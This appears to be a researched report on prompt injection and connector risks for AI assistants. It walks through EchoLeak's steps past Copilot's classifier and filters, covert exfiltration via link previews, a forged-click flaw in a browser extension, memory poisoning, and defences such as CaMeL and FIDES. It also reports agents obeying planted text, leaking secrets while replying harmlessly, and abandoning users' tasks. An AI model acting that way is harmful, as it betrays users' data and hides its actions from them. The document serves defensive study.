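*Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, by PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of connectors, found that 931 of 2,517 connectors, or 37%, changed between mid-May and the end of June 2026. That figure covers changes of any kind, and few of them were to permissions. But in July the Russian site SecurityLab ran an article based on these findings, *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (Antipov, 2026), under a headline to the effect that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their permissions in six weeks.

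| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed what inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding their own instructions to the context | 283 |
| New permission scopes (types of access that a connector requests at login) | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools to create, edit or delete | 21 |
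| Tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |

Slack's connector went from one permission scope to 34, Brex's added 16, and Dropbox's went from none to eight. If PromptArmor's total includes these, the three connectors account for 57 of the 86 new scopes, and at most 32 connectors, just over 1% of the sample, requested new permissions in the strict sense.

The rest could still do harm. Dropbox's connector also grew from 8 tools to 24, including its first four that could destroy data. A connector can gain such tools without asking for new permissions if the user granted broad access at the start. The 283 connectors with their own instructions were using a field that ChatGPT had only just introduced, which puts a vendor's text directly into the model's context. In one of them, the company Aleph asks the model to submit feedback whenever a tool gives poor results. PromptArmor points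 out that this feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with.

The 2,517 connectors in the sample probably include many that launched during the study, although PromptArmor describes them as already live. It counted only 1,442 across the two directories in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. The newer connectors had less time to change, so the share of older connectors that changed may well be higher than 37%. PromptArmor does not report any malicious changes. In most cases, ordinary companies seem to have been adding features, which makes a malicious change harder to spot.

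### Review, pinning and renewed approval

OpenAI still reviews plugins before listing them. According to its submission guide, ChatGPT then picks up changes to the MCP server automatically, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. A reply in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* describes a stricter system that freezes the list of tools at submission. The two accounts may date from different times. Even under the stricter system, calls go to the developer's live server, whose code can change while the list stays the same.

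Reviewers also cannot see everything that happens behind a server. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors then in Claude's directory appeared to pass requests to a second AI service. No directory's review covers packages that users install from elsewhere, as postmark-mcp's users did.

Invariant recommended pinning, in which the client stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's description and checks it before each use. Any change to the text changes the hash, so pinning would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. Pinning only the description would not have caught postmark-mcp, because the harmful change was in the code. Pinning the package version would have kept users on a clean copy. That works for software on the user's own computer, but a client cannot pin the code on someone else's server. A pinned package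 also stops receiving security fixes until somebody approves the new version.

Digital signatures prove who published a package and that nobody has altered it since, which helps against impostors but not against a publisher who releases malicious code. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version as easily as the 15 versions before it.

The client could also ask the user to approve a tool again after each change. PromptArmor counted about 3,500 new tools, rewritten descriptions and changed inputs in six weeks, or 1.4 per connector. Someone with ten connectors would get about two requests a week, nearly all for harmless changes, and would probably soon stop reading them. Asking only when a connector gains new powers would interrupt users much less, but it would miss changes like the one to Invariant's random-fact tool, which gained no powers and kept its name and inputs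 while its description changed.

Phone app stores have an easier job, because they deliver a finished program.

| | Phone app stores | ChatGPT's directory |
|---|---|---|
| First version | The store reviews it | OpenAI reviews it |
| Later changes | The store reviews updates, and the phone checks that the developer signed them | Eligible changes to the server go live after automated checks |
| What the user gets | Code that stays the same until the next update | A connection to a server that the developer can change at any time |
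| Contact with other apps | The operating system keeps apps apart | The model reads every connected app's descriptions and results together |

The difference in the third row is smaller than it looks, because many phone apps also rely on remote servers that no store inspects. The difference in the last row matters more. On a phone, a trivia app's description cannot change who the messaging app sends messages to, so a store can judge each app more or less separately.

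MCP lets servers label their tools, for example as read-only or as able to destroy data, and a tool without labels counts as risky by default. But in a March 2026 post about these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) warned that a dishonest server can call a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Even honest labels can miss dangerous combinations of tools. A tool that searches mail may be safe alone but dangerous beside one that can send data out, and users routinely combine tools from several servers. Five proposals for new labels were open at the time, and some would help a host notice such combinations. The maintainers recommended network controls or sandboxing to guarantee that a tool cannot leak data. Those would do little against the WhatsApp attack, which sent the data out through a tool the user had installed to send messages.

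## 2025 and 2026: attacks on assistants in everyday use

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published in June 2025, Simon Willison warned users not to give an assistant three things at once, a combination he named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that make the assistant send the private data to them. Any tool that loads a web page, displays an image or shows the user a link can serve as the outside channel.

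### 120 routes from a handful of apps

As with the 2023 plugins, apps that are safe alone can complete the trifecta when connected to the same assistant. A folder of tax records that only its owner can write to contains private data but no instructions from strangers. Adding a browsing tool brings in untrusted content and provides a way to send the data out.

As an illustration, suppose a user connects five apps that return outsiders' text, six that hold private data and four that can send data out. An attack needs one from each group, so there are up to 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 routes. An app can belong to more than one group, and a mail account belongs to all three, so as few as six apps could produce these counts.

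Because the numbers of apps in each role are multiplied, the risk can grow faster than the total number of apps. Connecting one more app that plays all three roles raises the count from 120 to 6 × 7 × 5 = 210. Disconnecting one of the original four senders instead lowers it only from 120 to 90. Disconnecting all four brings it to zero, but then the assistant can't send anyone a message.

Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks of this kind that researchers reported, usually by closing the channel that let the data out. Vendors cannot do the same for people who combine tools from different makers, which MCP encourages. Willison advises those users to avoid the combination entirely.

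That advice covers only data theft. An attacker who wants to destroy, alter or spend something needs only an assistant that reads untrusted content and has a tool that makes changes. Even if the user has closed every channel for stealing data, a planted instruction could still make the assistant cancel Saturday's restaurant booking, delete a file, change a sales record or make an unwanted purchase.

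### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, had all three parts of the trifecta in one product. It answers questions by searching an employee's mail, files and Teams chats, and anyone who knows the employee's address can add text to the mailbox. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company that now belongs to Cato Networks, found a way to exploit this and called it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the path:

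1. The attacker sent the employee an email. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions let it through, because it read like a message to a person.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question on a related topic, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and put sensitive information from its context into the address of an image in its reply.
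4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and the request carried the information to the attacker's server.

The attacker had no access to Copilot, which was open only to the organisation's staff. The attack relied on Copilot's permission to search on the employee's behalf. "Zero-click" means the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot.

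Microsoft also had safeguards to stop data from leaving. Copilot removed outside links from its replies but failed to recognise some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft service that fetched content from other servers on request. The attack got past all the safeguards in turn.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's database, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Ravia says that customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Aim Labs sells the kind of guardrail that Ravia recommends, so it has a commercial interest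 in the claim that existing safeguards are not enough, although the flaw itself was real.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as a new kind of attack. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's article, called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Its method of extracting data was indeed familiar, since ChatGPT had leaked data through images in 2023. How it reached the assistant was a bigger advance, because the victim only had to ask an ordinary work question. In Johann Rehberger's plugin attack, the user had to ask ChatGPT to read the attacker's page.

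Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published a year after the patch, records another Copilot flaw that let an outsider obtain information. Microsoft classed it as command injection, the same category as EchoLeak.

### Leaks that the reply doesn't show

An assistant can also make network requests before it replies to the user. Many assistants fetch a page as soon as its address appears in the conversation, and add its title, description and text to the context. An attacker who controls any of that text can try to make the model send another request.

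In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured how often this works. They built an agent that fetched link previews automatically and could make web requests. They put a secret in its context, asked it to summarise a page, and recorded every request that reached a server standing in for the attacker's. The planted instructions were in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent went straight to the page in half the runs and through a redirect in the other half.

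The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. It never did so in 120 runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user looked harmless, so checking only the replies would have missed nearly all the leaks.

In half the runs, the instructions made the agent split the secret across several requests. This is harder for a model to do, and 77% of these runs reached the attacker's server, compared with 99% when the agent sent the secret whole. But a filter that checks each request separately can miss a split secret. Sensitive data was recognisable in the first request in only 26% of the split runs, compared with 97% of the others.

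Lan and colleagues then tried several defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the attacker | A request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Markers around web content, labelling it as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction never to obey web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers and instruction together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
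| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |

With the list of approved domains, the model followed the planted instructions every time, but the software around it blocked every request. This result depends on the list rather than on how well the model resists injection, and the researchers had chosen an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list. EchoLeak got past a similar list through a service on an approved domain, and Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit redirects on trusted sites in the same way.

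The 88% rate is weak evidence about commercial assistants, because the agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small model that anyone can download, with minimal instructions and the secret in plain view. Lan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they did not test any, and in the 2026 public competition more capable models were not generally easier to attack. The more useful finding is that a user cannot tell from a harmless reply whether the agent also did something else.

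### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that lets Claude work on websites where the user is logged in. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported that other extensions could start some of Claude for Chrome's tasks. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version and confirmed the flaw.

Claude for Chrome starts one of nine ready-made tasks when the user clicks a particular button on Claude's website. It did not check whether the click came from the user or from a script, although the browser records the difference. A second, malicious extension with permission to run scripts on the site could therefore forge the click and use Claude's access to the user's accounts.

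Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Others work in the delivery service DoorDash, the property site Zillow and Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. TechRadar reports that the Salesforce task can change sales leads, so a forged click could change data as well as expose it. The Hacker News does not describe any way for the attacker to collect what Claude reads.

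In the default mode, the user still has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs immediately. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

The flaw remained after an earlier repair. In April, the security company LayerX found that another extension could give Claude any instruction, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to the nine fixed tasks, which greatly reduced what an attacker could request. Manifold reported the forged click on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and later closed it, explaining that the ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem and that a complete fix was still pending. On July 14, eight releases later, the flaw was still unpatched, although Manifold says one line of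 code would reject forged clicks.

Manifold also found that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn off the approval step. Only the extension can build that address, so an attacker would need another flaw to use it. Anthropic argued that the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has chosen to run unattended.

Manifold classifies the forged click as indirect prompt injection, but it is better described as an ordinary confused deputy, because Anthropic wrote the prompts and nobody planted text for the model to misread. The attack worked whether the user had chosen Opus, Sonnet or Fable, and better training would not have fixed the flaw. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped it with three other findings from the same ten days in July as examples of one shared flaw. All four may involve borrowed authority, but a missing check in a browser extension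 is much easier to repair than a model's tendency to follow planted text.

### Coding agents and project sites

Attackers can also target agents through software projects, because developers' agents read bug reports and comments from many people. In July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could make coding agents access sensitive data. The agents used the developer's permissions, which often extend well beyond the project containing the text.

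Willison had described a similar problem with GitHub's official MCP server a year earlier. The server could read public issues, which anyone can file, and the user's private code. It could also publish private data in a pull request, a proposed change to a project. Because this one server supplied the whole trifecta, a user who had connected only one trusted app was still exposed.

Attackers can also plant text outside the project site. In *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison reports a 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page that looked like a technical guide led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send them out through its browser.

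### Instructions stored in memory

Many assistants now keep a memory of facts and preferences and add parts of it to the context of later conversations. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed with a mock-up that planted text could return this way. If an assistant reads a stranger's claim in an email and stores it as a preference, the next conversation may contain nothing to show where the claim came from.

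Memory also weakens one way of avoiding the trifecta, which is to read outside mail in one conversation and work with private files in another. If the two conversations share a memory, text from the first can still affect the second. The false memory may also remain after the vendor blocks the original email.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, tested how much a stored instruction controls an agent's tool calls. They took 36 tools from each of two popular kits for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and gave each tool a safe version and a risky one. They planted a rule in the agent's memory that favoured the risky version, cleared the conversation, and gave the agent an ordinary task. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

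With the planted rule, agents chose the risky version in 97.2% to 100% of trials. In a second test, a planted rule disrupted the required order of steps in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. Such an agent might transfer money before checking the payment. Neither problem occurred when the agent's memory was empty or harmless. The rule still worked after more than 30 rounds. When the researchers corrected the agent in the conversation, it went back to the risky tool on later tasks.

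These rates measure how often the attack works once the rule is in the agent's memory. Agents are meant to follow stored preferences, and "always use this tool" could easily be the user's own wish. Getting the rule stored may be harder for an attacker. When the agent saved a summary of each conversation instead of the original text, the summary kept the rule only 61% to 64% of the time, but every rule that was kept still took effect. Storing the rule among 100 harmless memories did little to weaken the attack, which still succeeded at least 91.7% of the time.

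Xu and colleagues also tried a defence that keeps the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate memories. The stronger version adds an instruction for the model to ignore any preference that conflicts with a rule. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent still chose the risky tool.

| Kit and model | One shared memory | Separate memories | Separate memories, with rules ranked first |
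|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Separating the memories did little until the model also had a ranking to follow. Even then, the same Claude model failed in 2.8% of trials with one kit and 58.3% with the other. A developer therefore cannot assume a defence that works in one product will work in another, even with the same model.

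### From one email to a false memory

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a single email from a stranger could plant a false memory in an agent. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the memory, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a later conversation. The false memories could endanger the user's health, lose them money, mislead them, weaken their security or disrupt their work. Most of these harms fall outside the trifecta, because the attacker does not need to receive any data.

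The researchers trained a model called MemGhost to write the emails. They used a local stand-in for a personal agent and rewarded the model when the stand-in stored the memory without revealing it. In the final test, the researchers tried each email once, with no feedback from the target. The agents read it from a working mail server, among ordinary messages, either when the user asked or during a scheduled inbox check.

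With GPT-5.4, 87.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw succeeded during scheduled checks, and 75.0% succeeded when the user had asked it to read the mail. For an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. Five simpler, hand-written attacks never succeeded against either model. Training had apparently made both models resistant to familiar injections, but not to those of an attacker who had practised.

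The percentages overstate how often an arbitrary false memory would cause harm, because the researchers kept only the 108 of 200 candidate cases in which inserting the memory directly changed an agent's behaviour. They trained on 52 of these and tested on the other 56. *Bad Memory* (2026) also found that success and persistence vary substantially with the system, the model and the attacker's goal.

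Existing defences did poorly. DataSentinel, which checks incoming text, missed 92% of the emails. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, still stored the false memory 49% of the time. AgentDoG, which reviews everything an agent did during a task, missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude agent.

Simply asking the agent to report what it had checked and done worked better, reducing the attack's full success rate against OpenClaw from 75.0% to 1.8%. Across four combinations of agent and model, the rate was between 1.8% and 23.2%. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The request mostly exposed the attack without preventing it, so the user had to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. A scheduled check may not send the user a report.

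MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory 98% of the time when the user had asked it to read the mail, but the full success rate was only 21%, because the model tended to reveal the attack accidentally by including its reasoning in the reply. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents that work more quietly, which users generally prefer, may hide such attacks better.

Attackers can also use a stored memory to steal data. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a crafted email plants a memory that has no effect until the user discusses a sensitive topic, such as money, when it triggers an attempt to send data out. Someone who inspects the conversation in which the leak happens may find no email or suspicious web page.

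### Evidence of criminal use

EchoLeak, the forged click and the memory attacks were all demonstrations by researchers. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call that case the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in actual use, not that criminals used it.

There is better evidence of real attacks through hostile tools than through planted text. Examples include the mail package that copied its users' messages and the malicious skills for OpenClaw. The most specific figures on planted text concern businesses promoting themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported more than 50 distinct attempts to manipulate assistants' memories, a practice they called AI recommendation poisoning. According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, the researchers found these attempts in 60 days of email traffic and traced them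 to 31 companies in 14 industries.

The figures show that memory manipulation had spread beyond laboratories by early 2026, but they count attempts, whether or not the assistant's advice changed. The companies behind the attempts were ordinary businesses seeking favourable recommendations, which is a different motive from stealing email. Microsoft sells both the assistant and the security software, so it has reasons to publicise the threat and to reassure its customers.

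There is less evidence about criminals. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Developing tools shows intent and some investment, but not how many people have lost data or money. The same month, the security company Forcepoint described a scenario, not an actual incident, in which a false travel contact planted through a web page might resurface a month later. TechRadar covered this work in *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Forcepoint sells protection against data theft, so it benefits when customers take such scenarios seriously.

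Attacks on assistants can go unnoticed, so a lack of confirmed victims is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ransomware, whose operators announce themselves to collect payment. An employee whose assistant leaks a document through an image request may see only a normal answer. If an email has poisoned an assistant's memory, a user who follows the resulting bad advice may take it for an ordinary mistake by the model, and the email could be weeks old by then.

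## From 2025: system designs that limit what injected text can do

The list of approved domains that Lan and colleagues tried worked even though it didn't make the model harder to fool. Several research groups have designed whole assistants on the same principle. They assume that some injected text will always fool the model, and build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little damage. Because the software doesn't have to recognise attacks, rewording them doesn't help the attacker. However, the same limits sometimes stop the assistant from doing what the user asked.

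### One model plans and another reads

A month after ChatGPT's plugins launched, Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them in named variables. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

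1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as variable 1 and tells the privileged model only the variable's name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of variable 1. The controller shows the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as variable 2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display variable 2 to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary but cannot trigger a tool call, because the quarantined model, the only one that reads the email, has no tools. The privileged model may see the quarantined model's answer only if software can check it against a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", so the answer cannot contain a new instruction.

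Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build, and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo it. A malicious summary could also persuade the user to paste private data into a website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of their last meeting. The privileged model plans this correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though its plan has not changed.

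### The dinner errand as a program

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind closed this gap with CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Some of them had also built the AgentDojo test. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before any app has returned anything. For "Move Thursday's dinner and tell the guests", a simplified program might look like this:

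```
event = find_event("dinner", "Thursday")
mails = search_mail("dinner")
free  = free_evenings("this week")
day   = quarantined_model("Which evening suits the guests?", mails, choose_from=free)
table = find_table(day, people=event.party, nearest_to=event.time)
move_booking(event.booking, table)
move_event(event, table.time)
send_mail(to=event.guests, text="Dinner is now at " + table.time)
```

Like HuggingGPT, CaMeL plans before it reads, but its plan is a program, which can refer to values that aren't known yet. This program commits the assistant to whichever free evening suits the guests, rather than to Friday. The fourth line also lets Ben's email affect only the date of the dinner, a limit that an ordinary assistant cannot enforce.

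A custom interpreter then runs the program line by line, without showing the values to the privileged model. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. When the program computes one value from others, the new value inherits their labels.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `mails` (here, only Ben's email) | Ben | The user and Ben |
| `free` | The user's calendar | The user |
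| `day` | Ben's email and the user's calendar | The user, the only reader the two have in common |
| `event.guests` | The calendar entry, and whoever sent the invitation | The user and the guests |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the inputs against a policy. In Willison's example, the assistant can always fetch an email but can send one only to a trusted address. If the address is unfamiliar, the software can ask the user. The labels keep track of whose authority lies behind each input, which Hardy's compiler could not do.

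Suppose a stranger's email mentions the dinner and includes an instruction to forward the user's private mail. The search finds the email, and the instruction may well influence the quarantined model that reads it. But that model can only return one of the free evenings, and the program has no line that forwards mail. If the user had instead asked the assistant to write to "the people Ben mentions", the addresses would come from an email, and planted text could change them. The interpreter would check their label, which marks them as coming from an outsider, and the policy would block the message.

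CaMeL cannot stop a lie about the dinner. If someone posing as Ben writes that only Sunday works, the assistant moves the dinner to Sunday and sends the guests the wrong date. CaMeL does not block this because the program allows the email to change the date, which is all the email has changed.

The design could also improve privacy. The privileged model has to be good at planning and will probably run on an AI company's servers, but it receives only the user's request. A smaller quarantined model could read the mail on the user's own computer.

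### What the guarantee costs

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In later reruns, other researchers also found that few or no attacks succeeded, but some found that CaMeL completed few tasks. In *SecureClaw*'s (2026) test, none of 629 attacks worked against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks when nobody was attacking. SecureClaw, a rival system that keeps the ordinary loop of tool calls, completed 59 of the tasks and had a low but nonzero attack success rate.

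*MetaPermit* (2026) reports that when CaMeL ran with the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.7, much of its protection came from the assistant abandoning the user's task, which doesn't help the user much. In 5,581 attacked runs, both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of those runs, the assistant made at most two tool calls, usually looking something up and then stopping.

Some failures under attack would happen with any defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which the planted text replaces the bill the user wants to pay, so no assistant could have paid it.

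CaMeL's performance also depends on how testers set it up. An ordinary agent sees what a tool returns and then works out how to use it, while CaMeL's planner has to write code for output it has never seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) therefore had to add an exact description of each tool's output to get reasonable results, as CaMeL's designers had done. A developer needs to write this description only once for each tool.

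CaMeL also lowers task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, with its policies switched off, on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured a separate drawback of the policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They compared CaMeL with their own system, Randori, whose checks are always on. Each system tried 16 tasks three times, so the percentages are uncertain by roughly 20 points or more either way.

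| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |

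Planning in advance stopped nearly all the attacks on CaMeL. Switching on the policies stopped the last few, but roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL could complete. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, the attack needed a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain. For example, if the program only summarises recent transactions, an attacker cannot make it send money. The policies matter in the other 47 pairings, where the user's task already involves the kind of call the attacker wants.

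Policies also matter when the planner writes an unsafe program. One task asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. Without policies, an attacker who controlled the file could again control what the assistant did.

### Labels inside an ordinary agent

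Microsoft's FIDES labels data within the usual loop, in which the model chooses each call after seeing the previous result. Every piece of data gets two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Information-flow control means tracking such labels through a computation and checking them before any data leaves the system.

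These designs rely mainly on two kinds of rule. The assistant may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if everything that led to the action is trusted. It may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

If the model read every result directly, one email would make its whole context untrusted, and it could not take any consequential action afterwards. FIDES therefore hides a result in a variable whenever showing it would tighten the restrictions on the context. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. It can also open the variable, but then it can no longer take consequential actions.

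There is a middle course for errands such as "If there is a meeting request in my last three emails, put it in my calendar":

1. The assistant fetches the emails, and FIDES hides them in a variable.
2. A quarantined model answers a single question about them, whether they contain a meeting request, with yes or no.
3. The planning model reads that answer. A policy can allow this, because one bit of untrusted information is unlikely to carry an attack.
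4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a second variable, and the assistant passes it to the calendar unread.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They left out the yes-or-no answers, which they found unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The last row of the table shows how many tasks depend on data, which means the right next step depends on what a tool returns.

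| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Tasks that depend on data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Without policies, attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With policies, the researchers counted no real successes against either. The security therefore comes from the policies, and FIDES recovers some of the utility lost to them. Averaged over the four sets of apps, the ordinary agent's utility fell from 84% to 42% with policies, while FIDES's utility with policies was 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

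Another way to limit damage is to separate the apps. IsolateGPT, a research system, runs each app in its own compartment behind a central hub. Iqbal and colleagues recommended this kind of isolation after surveying plugins. In the dinner errand, the calendar compartment could process a malicious invitation without direct access to the mail tool. Any request for mailbox data would have to go through the hub, where the software or the user could refuse it.

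Compartments separate apps from each other, so they do little against an attack that starts and ends in the same app, such as the mail app. Labels are attached to the data, so they still apply inside a single app, where the software can treat the body of an email differently from the user's address book. However, compartments don't require anyone to label each field. They also directly limit an untrustworthy app, whereas CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the tools are trustworthy.

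FIDES's flexibility requires more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The version based on CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The version based on FIDES used about 30 times as many, because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step.

### Simpler rules for developers

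Few developers will write a custom interpreter, so *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) offers simpler ways to restrict an agent. It applies them to ten cases, from a basic assistant for operating-system functions to a general software engineer. The paper argues, as quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, that a general-purpose agent built on current language models probably cannot offer reliable guarantees. It recommends that developers ask which narrower agents can do useful work safely, and remove the ability to do anything else.

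For example, a restaurant could offer an assistant that reads a customer's message and picks one of three actions: show the opening hours, show free tables, or pass the message to a person. Planted text could make it pick the wrong action, but the worst outcome would be an irrelevant reply. That assistant could not move Thursday's dinner, because that requires combining information from several places.

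Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reduces the matter to something a team can check in a meeting. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside world.

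An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, since the third property includes changing things as well as sending data out. It applies to an agent that could delete files because of instructions in a stranger's email, if the files count as a sensitive system. If they don't, the agent has only two of the properties, and the diagram that Conffab reproduces labels every pair as safe. That label overstates the safety, since an agent that reads strangers' text and can post publicly could embarrass its owner without touching any private data.

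"In one session" is also a weak boundary for an assistant whose memory carries over to later sessions. Even the dinner errand has all three properties, so by this rule the assistant should not complete it unsupervised.

### Errands that depend on what a message says

All these designs try to stop outsiders' text from deciding what the assistant does. But people often want such text to guide the assistant, for example when they ask it to pay the bill in a file.

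Most of the banking tasks that FIDES failed were of this kind, and the failures were intended. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the policy blocked the payment. Garby and colleagues mention a similar result from TypeGuard, another system that enforces such policies. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with policies. TypeGuard's designers concluded that many of the tasks require flows of information that no secure policy would allow.

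They handled this by asking the user, whereas Randori uses endorsement, deliberately marking a piece of untrusted data as trusted. Its planner can do this when it writes the program, before it has read any outside text, so an attacker's text cannot influence what it endorses. Without this ability, Randori's score with the model Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

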